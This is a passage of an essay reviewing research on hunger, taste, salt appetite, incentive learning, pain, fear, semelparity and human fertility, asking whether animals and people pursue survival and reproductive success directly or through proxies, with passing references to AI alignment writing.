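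The early fall in activity lasts only if food follows. Chen and colleagues found that the smell of hidden peanut butter lowered the activity slightly, but the effect disappeared within eight minutes. When they took chow away after two minutes, the activity rose again over the next several minutes. Betley and colleagues found that a wooden block also caused a brief fall, which ended soon after the mouse touched it. So something that looks or smells like food can briefly fool an animal, but its hunger soon returns.

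Chen and colleagues suggest that the early fall stops an animal from searching for food once it has found some. That doesn't explain why the mouse goes on to eat when the neurons that made it hungry are already quiet. One possibility they raise is that mice learn from experience that the discomfort comes back if they don't eat. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports evidence for another explanation, that the activity before a meal has a lasting effect that makes food more attractive. In that study, mice overate a food they had earlier been given just after the neurons were stimulated. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, a more recent paper, offers a mechanism. AgRP activity increased the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in response to food, but not to an inedible object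 or a drug.

Both explanations may be right, since hunger could be unpleasant and also make food more attractive. Neither requires the mouse to know anything about energy reserves or starvation.

### Sweetness and what follows it

Hunger makes an animal eat, but does little to guide its choice of food. Some food preferences are inborn. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of sugar solution on the tongues of babies a few hours old, before their first feed. Their faces relaxed and they licked their lips, while a bitter solution made them grimace. Mice that have never tasted artificial sweetener or fat are also drawn to both, according to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*.

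The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses taste as its main human example of a proxy. It argues that natural selection could more easily attach pleasure to certain tastes than to a concept such as nutrition, which our ancestors' brains lacked. This describes a newborn's liking for sugar well, but it leaves out how much a body can learn about food after swallowing it.

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need in order to respond to sweetness. These mice nevertheless developed a strong preference for sugar solutions. Drinking sugar also released dopamine in their ventral striatum, a brain area where tasty food normally has that effect. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a test in which such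 mice got sugar on one side of a cage and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, on the other. They could taste neither as sweet. Afterwards two groups showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the sugar side. Mice that also lacked a particular group of neurons in the hypothalamus showed no preference (50%), so the learning seems to depend on those cells.

This kind of learning can overrule an inborn preference. In the fat study, mice given a choice between artificial sweetener and a fat emulsion at first preferred the sweetener, but within two days they were drinking the fat almost entirely. Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that sweetness without nutrition still made mice prefer a solution and drink more of it, but was much less effective at getting them to work for it. So mice like sweetness on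 its own, but it does not stay as attractive to them as sugar.

The gut might be detecting sugar itself rather than its calories. De Araujo and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the mice learned to seek calories, but a sugar solution differs from water in more than its energy content. In the fat study, mice given a choice between fat and sugar with equal calories still switched to fat, so calories cannot explain that preference. In *Post-oral appetite stimulation by sugars and nonmetabolizable sugar analogs* (2013), Zukerman, Ackroff and Sclafani put a sugar-like molecule that the body cannot use for energy into the stomachs of mice, and the mice came to prefer the flavour that went with it. The gut's signal is a closer proxy for nutrition than taste is, but it is still a proxy, because a molecule of the right shape can trigger it without providing energy.

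Taste also affects when a meal ends. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* describes appetite-suppressing neurons that responded about as strongly when mice licked sucralose as when they licked glucose, but did not respond when sucralose went directly into the stomach. The brain thus uses sweetness as an early estimate of how much energy will arrive.

Tasty food can raise total intake. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, ordinary female mice on a fatty diet ate 16 kcal a day, and 18 kcal when they could also eat a ball of chocolate. Mice without TRPM5, a protein involved in taste, ate 13 kcal either way, because they ate less of the other food when they had chocolate. The comparison is imperfect, since these mice ate less to begin with and TRPM5 also acts outside the mouth. But it fits the idea that animals regulate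 their energy intake fairly well until the taste of food gives them another reason to eat.

### Salt and thiamine

Food has to supply more than calories. Rats cope quite differently with shortages of sodium and of thiamine (vitamin B1), which shows how specific an inborn desire can be and what an animal does when it lacks one.

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) studied rats that had never been short of sodium. Each time a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found the solution disgusting and learned to retreat from the lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Another lever, on the other side, came out before sugar, and the rats approached and nibbled it.

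After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe sodium loss. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. The salt had always tasted disgusting to them, so past pleasure could not explain the change. The drugs did not increase their interest in the sugar lever or in a control lever that predicted nothing. When their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its appeal.

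The rats had to learn that the lever meant salt, but their appetite for salt when short of sodium seems to be inborn. Two findings suggest that this drive has a narrower target than the body's need for sodium. The rats gnawed a piece of metal that contained no salt and had only ever come before it. And in *Taste preferences for lithium chloride by adrenalectomized rats* (1963), Marvin Nachman reported that rats losing sodium after an operation readily drank lithium chloride. It is toxic and contains no sodium, but it tastes like table salt, so the rats were after the taste. Experience can also weaken this inborn appetite. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (2014), Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues found that one day of drinking strong salt water was enough.

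Rats seem to have no such inborn appetite for thiamine. Early researchers noticed that rats short of the vitamin choose diets that contain it. Paul Rozin's experiments in the 1960s suggested that these rats gradually learn to avoid the familiar foods that lack thiamine, according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on landmark studies of eating. A deficient rat feels ill, comes to dislike what it has been eating, and so becomes readier to try something else. If the new food makes it better, it can also learn to like that food.

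In *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued that learning of this kind explains most such "specific hungers". This learning needs two special features, which also protect rats from poison. Rats connect illness with tastes much more readily than with sights or sounds, and they can do so even when the illness comes hours after the meal.

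This method works for nutrients that no taste receptor detects, but a rat that is avoiding its old diet cannot recognise thiamine in a new one before trying it. Gietzen and Nicolaidis similarly found that rats short of protein or of an essential amino acid, a building block of protein that the body cannot make, favoured a new diet because they were averse to the familiar deficient one, although the new diet was deficient too. Learning would presumably correct the mistake, but only after the rats had eaten the new diet long enough to feel its effects.

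### What a rat has to learn about its own hunger

The salt experiment suggests that a change in the body immediately changes what an animal wants. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that this is often untrue of actions an animal has learned to perform for food. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it might teach people about AI safety, compares the two findings in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

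In one experiment he describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so that the rats could not learn anything new during the test. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have relieved their thirst better than dry pellets. Other rats had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever. In the same test, those rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

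An animal has to experience a food or drink in a particular state of need before that need changes how hard it works to get it, which Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning. Rats that learned to press for food when well fed did not press vigorously when hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Conversely, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed no less after a good meal, unless they had already eaten the pellets when full. The effect of this experience depended on how long the rats had been training.

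This complicates the devaluation test. A full rat that keeps pressing the lever may be acting out of habit, or it may be working for the food because it has not yet learned that it enjoys the food less when full. Experimenters therefore need to let animals sample the food while full before testing them.

It also counts against the idea that rats press levers to keep themselves nourished. A rat with that aim would work harder for food as soon as it was hungry. Rats instead seem to work for a particular food whose value they have learned by eating it.

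Researchers have not yet fully explained the contrast with salt. Byrnes thinks it depends mainly on how soon the animal expects the food. In the salt experiment, the lever appeared for eight seconds and the salt followed at once, whereas a rat that pressed a lever for food then had to walk to a tray and open a flap. He suggests that inborn circuits respond when the animal expects something to enter its mouth immediately, but barely respond to a plan that is several steps from eating. Balleine's results offer some support for this. Hungry rats that had trained when well fed were slow to press the lever but often opened the flap, while well-fed rats that had trained hungry kept pressing the lever without opening the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might explain these results, although later experiments designed to examine the question also found that incentive learning mattered less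 for actions closer to the food. Other researchers think that reactions to a cue and deliberate actions depend on different kinds of learning.

Dickinson had a similar experience, which Byrnes retells. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. He had already acquired an aversion to watermelon when he set out, but it had not yet affected his plans.

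### People and ultra-processed food

People also learn about food from its effects, though the evidence is weaker than in rodents. In a 2012 review, *Flavour–nutrient learning in humans: an elusive phenomenon?*, Martin Yeomans discussed the many experiments that had failed to teach people to prefer a flavour by pairing it with calories. They may have failed because people already know too many flavours, or because the laboratory methods were poor. A person's appetite may therefore not adjust to a new food as a mouse's does.

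The best evidence on how well appetite adjusts comes from trials of ultra-processed food, which means industrial products made largely from ingredients extracted from other foods, usually with additives such as flavourings. Most soft drinks, packaged snacks and ready meals are ultra-processed. In the first controlled trial, *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a hospital research unit for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a minimally processed one, in random order. The two diets' meals, as served, had the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they liked.

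Participants ate about 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the comparison diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. They did not rate the ultra-processed meals as more pleasant, so better taste probably doesn't explain why they ate more. They did eat those meals faster. The solid food in them also had more calories per gram, because the researchers had matched the diets overall by adding fibre to the drinks.

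Later trials found effects in the same direction. In Japan, Hamano and colleagues (2024) gave nine overweight men each kind of diet for a week, and the men ate about 800 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed one. Dicken and colleagues (2025) ran a longer and more realistic trial in England, in which 55 adults received food at home for eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.1% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1% on the ultra-processed one. So ultra-processed food does not always cause weight gain, and its nutritional make-up matters.

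Researchers disagree about what causes the overeating. David Ludwig and colleagues objected that Hall's two-week periods were too short to learn much about obesity, which develops over years. Others suspect particular properties of the food, such as soft texture and energy density, more than processing itself. Soft texture may matter because people can swallow soft food before they begin to feel full. In a Dutch trial whose results were reported in 2025, participants ate ultra-processed food on both diets but consumed over 300 kcal a day less when its texture made them eat slowly. Interim results that Hall presented in 2024 suggested that people overate much less when ultra-processed meals had fewer calories per gram and fewer of the combinations of fat, sugar and salt that researchers call hyperpalatable.

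If people overeat largely because of food's texture and energy density, then the proxies that fail include those that end a meal. A person who stops eating after a certain volume of food or amount of chewing will take in a suitable amount of energy only if each mouthful contains about as much energy as it used to. The usual explanation of modern diets, that people crave sugar because it was once scarce, addresses only why they start eating.

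### Eating against appetite

Artificial sweeteners are much like the sweet but empty pellet in the first section's imagined experiment. People who buy diet drinks usually know that the drinks contain almost no energy, and often choose them for that reason. They still enjoy the taste, so their liking for sweetness can't depend on a mistaken belief that it will nourish them.

A separate question is whether the body detects the missing calories and makes up for them. In *A Trial of Sugar-free or Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Body Weight in Children* (2012), de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 Dutch children one can a day of a drink containing either sugar or sweeteners, without telling them which. After 18 months, the children on the sugar-free drink had gained 6.35 kg on average, and the others 7.37 kg. If the first group had eaten enough extra food to replace the missing 104 kcal a day, the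 two groups should have gained about the same, so their appetites evidently did not fully adjust for the missing energy.

In 2023 the World Health Organization nevertheless advised against using sweeteners to control weight. Trials had mostly found small short-term benefits, but long-term studies of people's habits linked sweeteners with weight gain and disease. The long-term studies are hard to interpret, because people who are already gaining weight are more likely to switch to diet drinks.

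A dieter may be just as hungry as someone who has run out of food, and may want cake just as much, but believes that eating less will be better in the long run. People can resist hunger for a long time, and some hunger strikers have done so until they died. But most people who lose weight eventually regain it. Betley and colleagues suggest that activity like that of AgRP neurons may contribute to the low mood that often makes diets hard to maintain. Knowing that one has plenty of stored fat does not appear to stop this activity.

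Drugs such as semaglutide let people change the drive itself. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and so reduces appetite in someone who has not eaten. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), Wilding and colleagues gave 1,961 adults either the drug or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, those on the drug had lost 14.9% of their weight, and those on the placebo 2.4%. Both groups had advice and presumably wanted to lose weight, so most of the difference came from the change in appetite. In a follow-up of some of the participants, those who had taken the drug regained about two-thirds of the lost weight in the year after treatment ended.

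People take such drugs for many reasons, including appearance, knee trouble and blood pressure. Someone who takes one because a doctor has warned them of an early death is acting on a goal of survival, as no rat in these experiments was. But they learned from the doctor how food affects that goal, and they will probably be as hungry as before if they stop the injections.

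## Breathing, pain and fear: is there a drive to stay alive?

If any drive aims at survival itself, it should be among those that respond to emergencies such as suffocation, serious injury or a predator's attack, which can kill within minutes. Hunger may be a poor test, because missing a meal is rarely dangerous.

### The urge to breathe

People need to breathe mainly because the brain soon fails without oxygen. Yet the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, a waste product of the body's use of oxygen. *The physiology of survival* (Baker, Jones and colleagues, 2025) explains that carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and that receptors in the brainstem and in some large arteries detect the change. The receptors in the arteries also respond to low oxygen, but this normally contributes little. *A Physiological Overview of the Demands, Characteristics, and Adaptations*, a review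 of research on artistic swimmers, attributes the urge to the rise in carbon dioxide rather than the fall in oxygen.

On land, rising carbon dioxide is a good proxy for lack of oxygen, because when an animal can't breathe, carbon dioxide builds up as oxygen runs down. It is less reliable when swimming underwater. The muscles use oxygen quickly, and a swimmer can faint before feeling a strong urge to breathe, or very soon after. This happens to fit and experienced people, even in shallow pools. Baker and colleagues cite two reports that together describe 66 such incidents, and an analysis suggesting that 15 of 60 snorkelling deaths in Australia happened this way. Nobody in Baker's family had heard of the danger when Baker's son lost consciousness in a pool on a family holiday, and he survived because his father was watching.

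The wish to live cannot help a swimmer who has no sign of being in danger. In many of the cases, swimmers may have felt some urge to breathe but misread or overrode it because they were intent on a record or on spearing a fish. Baker and colleagues advise coaches that athletes should never ignore a strong urge to breathe. It matters as much for safety that a swimmer who feels no urge may still be close to fainting.

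### Injury without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their injuries show how much people rely on pain for protection. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to SCN9A, a gene that nerve cells need to send pain signals. All six people they examined had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which others noticed only because the child limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers had first heard of the condition through a boy who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him.

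These children could feel touch and see their own blood. If they had an inborn drive to preserve their bodies that worked independently of pain, we would expect it to have stopped them from biting through their tongues. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes a similar case in two littermates that did not react to painful stimuli and had fractures and burns.

It is less clear how far knowledge can replace the signal. A toddler does not know that biting its tongue is harmful, so the worst childhood injuries are little guide to what happens to people who do know. *Case Report*, an account of a 37-year-old woman with the condition, lists injuries to her eyes and tongue, burns and minor fractures, all from childhood, and almost no other medical problems before she gave birth. She had presumably learned to be careful. But *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a more recent case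 study, warns that injuries and broken bones often build up unnoticed. An adult who knows that a broken ankle needs rest will keep walking on it if she cannot feel that it is broken. Pain also works without effort, whereas someone who relies on knowledge has to keep remembering to check the bath water.

### Fear and survival circuits

In *Rethinking the emotional brain* (2012), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed that animals have a set of "survival circuits", each dealing with a particular need such as defence, feeding or fluid balance. His list also includes reproduction, although it doesn't help keep the individual alive. Fear looks like the best candidate for a general survival drive, since people can be afraid of almost anything that might kill them, but LeDoux thinks this impression comes from human thought about danger.

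LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, adds that every organism has to meet these needs, but each species does so with circuits suited to its body. For example, some mammals flee by running and others by swimming. Bacteria move away from harmful chemicals without a nervous system, so an organism can behave in ways that keep it alive without having any aim.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a rat hears a tone and then gets a mild shock. Soon the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. These reactions depend on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. In people, threatening images shown too briefly to notice can activate the amygdala and produce bodily reactions even though the viewers report no fear, and some patients with a damaged amygdala can still feel afraid. LeDoux concludes that the circuit controlling the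 defensive reaction does not itself produce the feeling of fear, which he attributes to the cortex.

The tone experiment also bears on whether the rabbit in the first section has a separate alarm for each kind of danger or a single aim of staying alive. The rat's defences are more flexible than a fixed set of alarms, because almost any sound can come to trigger them. But the rat learns to fear the tone because a painful shock follows it, and it freezes at the tone even though the shock is not deadly.

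Critics of LeDoux's proposal object mostly to how it uses the word "fear". Some researchers hold that circuits deep in the brain produce the feeling as well as the behaviour, in both rats and people. One colleague complained that LeDoux's approach would take psychiatry back to a time when subjectivity dominated the field. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, observes that everyone can recognise fear in many animals, but scientists do not agree on what it is. This dispute matters a great deal for animal welfare but less for the question of aims, because a rat might be terrified of a cat without having any idea that the cat could end its life.

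A better argument for a general drive is that the circuits affect one another. *The risks of unconcern* quotes LeDoux himself as writing that an active survival circuit inhibits other activities, focuses attention and starts learning. A rat that stops eating when it smells a cat behaves as if it ranked safety above food. But the defensive circuit could produce this behavior by suppressing feeding directly, without a general drive.

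### What animals may understand about death

An animal that wants to stay alive must have some idea of death. Many animals react to corpses, but they may be reacting to a simple cue. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, and experiments in the 1950s showed that they will also carry out a live, struggling ant that smells of oleic acid, which forms in dead ants.

The philosopher Susana Monsó, in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* (2019), proposes that an animal has a minimal concept of death if it expects an individual to behave as living things do, and then grasps that this one no longer does and never will again. As *Mortality Awareness* summarises her view, the animal's reaction should be learned, flexible and not dependent on one particular cue, so the ants do not meet her criteria.

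Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020), in *Death is common, so is understanding it*, argue that the concept of death is less difficult and less rare among other animals than researchers who study animals' responses to death have generally assumed. They think these researchers overestimate the intellect it requires and focus too much on grief. An animal could understand death without mourning. A predator, for example, has many chances to learn the difference between prey lying still and prey that will never get up.

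Even if they are right, the minimal concept of death falls well short of a survival goal. *Mortality Awareness* describes a scheme in which the full human concept has seven components. These include the two in Monsó's minimal version, as well as the knowledge that all living things die and that one will die oneself. A wolf could know that a dead elk will stay dead without applying the idea to wolves, let alone to itself. *The importance of end-of-life welfare*, which is sympathetic to Monsó's work, also distinguishes what animals may grasp from the "rich" concept of personal mortality that most humans have.

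The first section's test for a survival goal was whether an animal avoids a new threat once it learns that the threat is deadly. This would be hard to test, because a monkey that avoided a new fruit after seeing another monkey die from eating it might only have picked up the other's distress. The lack of evidence from this test therefore doesn't prove that no animal has a survival goal, but the behaviour of the animals discussed so far can be explained without one.

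### When natural selection favours an early death

We also have reason not to expect survival to be every animal's highest aim, because natural selection can favour even a trait that kills an animal if that animal or its relatives leave more young as a result.

Antechinuses are small insect-eating marsupials from Australia. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026), a review of species that breed only once, reports that the males mate over a few days at about 11 months old, in bouts of 12 to 14 hours, and all die within two to three weeks. Stress hormones shut down their immune systems and break down their tissues. A male dies whether he has mated often or not at all, and only castrated males survive. Females share the males' nests and habitat but can live two years and breed twice, so the males' surroundings do not explain the difference.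 The likely cause is competition between males, because females mate with several males and the males that put the most effort into mating father the most young.

Male antechinuses forage less during the breeding season and eventually cannot find enough food to maintain themselves, according to *Response of the Agile Antechinus to Habitat Edge, Configuration and Condition*. For those weeks, at least, the drive to mate outweighs the drive to eat. Their later death is less informative about their drives, because their hormones kill them whatever they do.

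While mating, the male Australian redback spider somersaults so that his abdomen lies over the female's fangs, and in about 65% of matings she begins to eat him. Andrade (1996), in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider*, found that males that were eaten mated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males that survived. Females that ate their mates were also more likely to reject the next male. Snow and Andrade (2004), in *Pattern of sperm transfer in redback spiders*, report that matings averaged 25 minutes with cannibalism and 11 minutes without.

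A hypothetical example shows how being eaten by his mate can leave a male with more offspring. Suppose a female lays 200 eggs, and a male fathers 80% of them if she eats him and 50% if she doesn't. Being eaten then gives him 60 extra offspring. If he lives and finds a second female, he can expect another 100, so surviving gives him more offspring on average only if his chance of finding her exceeds 60%. In the wild, more than 80% of males die without finding even one mate.

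Biologists disagree about parts of this account. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez cite a model in which male self-sacrifice can evolve even when males that survive mating have good prospects. Boisseau, Wilder and Barry (2016), in *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance*, did not find the second of Andrade's advantages, because females that had eaten their mate were as receptive to a new male as those that had not. But the cannibals' young survived better and grew faster, which may be another benefit to the father.

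A male redback has two organs for transferring sperm, and the female has two places to store it, so he needs to survive the first copulation to fill both. About one male in eight fails to, and may lose half his offspring to a rival. *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* reports that males of redbacks and a related species skip the somersault when they mate with a female that is not quite adult. In another spider, *Argiope bruennichi*, *Exploiting a moment of weakness* (Uhl, Zimmer and colleagues, 2015) found that 97% of males survived mating with a female that was moulting and could hardly move, compared with 20% in ordinary matings. The survivors fathered about as many young. None of these spiders needs to know anything about offspring. A male redback could follow a rule such as "somersault if the female is adult".

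About 0.5% of known animal species breed just once. In most others, an adult that survives can breed again, so selection has given animals many drives that help keep them alive.

### The human wish to live

People do have a survival goal in the sense defined in the first section. A cancer patient who accepts months of chemotherapy feels worse for it, and no drive rewards the treatment. People also use seat belts and vaccines, which their ancestors didn't have. LeDoux gives the example of someone trapped on a mountain, who may fear dying of hunger, thirst or cold. Separate circuits deal with these needs, but the person understands all three as ways to die. LeDoux thinks this requires an awareness of oneself as having a past, a present and a possible future.

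At least part of this goal is learned. Children come to understand death gradually, and adults learn much of what they know about avoiding it from other people. But knowing that they will die doesn't explain why people mind. The simplest explanation is that most things people want, such as seeing a daughter grow up, require them to be alive, so anyone who plans ahead has a reason to survive. People may also dread death because they associate it with pain, breathlessness and fear, which they already dislike. Or natural selection may have given humans some aversion to the idea of death itself. These explanations are compatible but hard to test separately, because nearly everyone who understands death also has plans and has felt pain. A parent who runs into a burning house for a child might value their own life mainly for the child's sake, or might value it for its own sake but value the child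 more.

The strength of the goal of staying alive varies widely, even within one person. Many smokers want to live, yet continue to smoke for decades after learning that cigarettes are likely to shorten their lives. The same people jump out of the way of a car without thinking about death. The car sets off a defensive reaction at once, while the harm from a cigarette is years away and the craving is immediate. Smokers who try to quit often use nicotine patches, which weaken the craving that competes with their wish to live.

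## Sex, children and status: do people pursue reproductive success?

The desires for sex, children and social status are closer to a desire for reproductive success than even a strong wish to live is. Status once helped people get both sex and children. If any animal deliberately pursued reproductive success, it would be humans, because they know how babies are made, they can count their descendants, and many of them can now decide how many children to have.

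### Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception separates sex from reproduction, roughly as artificial sweetener separates sweetness from calories. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023) reports that 874 million women were using modern methods in 2021. Their purpose is usually to prevent pregnancy, so they aren't mistaken about the result, as a monkey might be with an empty pellet. On those occasions, at least, people want sex for something other than children.

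That doesn't yet show that their fitness is lower than it could be. A couple who put off a second child until the first can walk may raise more children than a couple who leave it to chance. The number of children people end up with is better evidence, and it has fallen. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. (This is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life.) A rich country needs about 2.1 to keep its population steady without migration. More than two-thirds of people now live in countries below that level, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

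The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate as of 2026, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* explains that they put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 children per woman, because more people die young in poor countries, and that the UN's central projection puts the fall below replacement two decades away. Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. PLN Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report on the paper, gives 2025 figures of 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia and 1.52 for Brazil.

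*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists "adaptive lag" as one evolutionary explanation for falling birth rates. On this account, selection never shaped people to choose a family size, because a desire for sex was enough to produce children until modern contraception separated the two. This can't be the whole explanation, because French couples began having smaller families in the late eighteenth century and much of Europe followed in the nineteenth, long before the pill. Couples relied largely on withdrawal and abstinence, which are unpleasant and unreliable, so they must have had some reason to want fewer children.

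### Could a small family leave more descendants?

Low fertility counts against fitness maximisation only if larger families would have left more descendants. Parents have limited time and food, so each extra child leaves less for the others. Kaplan, Hooper and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring. Suppose a woman has twenty fertile years. If she gives birth every two years, she has ten children, and if three in ten survive, she raises three. If she gives birth every four years, she has five, and if four in five survive, she raises four.

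The best-known test of this idea comes from the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert. !Kung women carried their young children on long trips to gather food, so a mother whose children were close in age had a much heavier load. In *Bushman birth spacing* (1986), the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones used women's birth histories and found that more children died when the gaps between births were short. Women had the most surviving children when the gaps were about four years, which was close to the typical gap among the !Kung.

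The result has not held up everywhere. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado concluded in 1996 that women among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, would have left more descendants if they had spaced their births more closely. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, because a healthy woman with plenty of help may both give birth more often and lose fewer children, which hides the harm that short gaps do. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, found that in landless families each additional birth added fewer grandchildren than the one before, because a smaller share of the woman's children lived to have their own. Landowning families showed no such decline.

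Even a perfect match among the !Kung would not mean that mothers were planning for descendants. They nursed their children very frequently for about three years, and frequent nursing suppresses ovulation. They also carried children for longer where there were more predators, according to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, which delayed the next conception. A mother who wanted only to feed and protect the child she had would have had much the same gaps between births.

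One hypothesis about modern populations was that parents who have few children can educate them better, and so end up with more grandchildren. Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested this in *Does observed fertility maximize fitness among New Mexican men?* (1995), with data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque. Children from larger families did get less education and earn less, but they did not go on to have fewer children themselves, so the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Few of the men had close to the number of children that would have maximised their fitness.

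Two generations might be too few to show the benefits of wealth. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants down to the great-grandchildren, recording each generation's school performance, income and number of children. People with small families had more successful descendants, especially if they were well off to begin with, but they did not have more descendants. The number of children someone had strongly predicted how many descendants they had generations later. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013), which draws on the same cohort, confirms that people with many siblings tend to have lower education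 and income.

A defender of fitness maximisation can still say that four generations are not enough to test the idea. James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested in 1999 that high-status families survive rare disasters better, so a small, rich family could leave more descendants in the very long run. But a line that averages 2.5 children per generation will have almost eight times as many descendants after four generations as one that averages 1.5. The smaller line's members would have to be almost eight times as likely to survive the disaster for the two lines to end up equal. Such disasters may have happened in the past, but it is hard to believe that parents in Stockholm are keeping their families small to prepare for one.

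Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that modern people have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness. In Kaplan's view, parents keep investing in a child for as long as it seems to improve the child's prospects. Among foragers the gains soon level off, because a child can eat only so much food and usefully learn only so much hunting, so parents put their remaining effort into another child. Where wages depend on education, the gains continue through university and beyond. If that is right, parents care about how well each of their children does, which used to be a good proxy for the number of their descendants but was no longer one in Albuquerque.

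### What status still brings

*Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) points out that rank within a group affects a person's access to food, territory, mates and allies. Selection might therefore have favoured people who wanted rank. Turke and Betzig (1985) studied Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 residents, where people valued wealth and status and sought them whenever they could. Men with more of both also had more children.

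In industrial societies this link is often weak, and for women it tends to run the other way. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that among Chilean women past childbearing age, those in higher socioeconomic positions had fewer children. In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Daniel Pérusse suspected that the desire for status was still connected to reproduction, but that contraception was hiding the connection.

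Pérusse asked 433 men in Quebec about their income, education, occupation, recent sexual partners and how often they had sex with each one. He used their answers to estimate how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception. The estimate gives more weight to new partners than to repeated sex with the same one. If each act has a 3% chance of leading to conception, a hundred acts with one woman give a 95% chance of a single pregnancy, while ten acts with each of ten women give 2.6 pregnancies on average.

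Status did not correlate with the number of children the men actually had, but it correlated strongly with the estimated conceptions, accounting for as much as 62% of the variation in them. The data have obvious weaknesses. Men exaggerate, and high-status men may exaggerate more. Without contraception, many of their partners would presumably have said no. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if men want status and sex, women find status attractive, and none of them are tracking births. The behaviour that used to produce children continues, but contraception prevents it from doing so.

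### Is there a separate desire for children?

Many people want a child before there is any particular child to be attached to. Dynomight observes in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that people freeze eggs, go through painful fertility treatment and spend years trying to adopt. If people had only a sex drive and a fondness for babies once they arrived, reliable contraception should have nearly ended childbearing, but it has not.

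Gary and Sandra Brase (2012), in *Emotional regulation of fertility decision making*, found that both men and women report a sudden longing for a baby, which many call "baby fever". Pleasant contact with babies strengthened it. Crying, dirty nappies and thoughts of the money, career prospects and freedom they would lose by having a child weakened it. The longing therefore seems to respond to babies much as appetite responds to food. The demographer Caroline Foster suggested in 2000 that selection had given people a disposition to nurture rather than a desire for offspring, and that people with this disposition who can foresee the pleasure of nurturing will want at least one child. Her account is hard to distinguish from an inborn wish for children, since both predict that childless people will long for a baby, but the two differ on how many children people would want. One or two children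 might satisfy a disposition to nurture, and in European surveys that Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan reviewed in *Two Is Best?* (2014), people usually named two as the ideal number.

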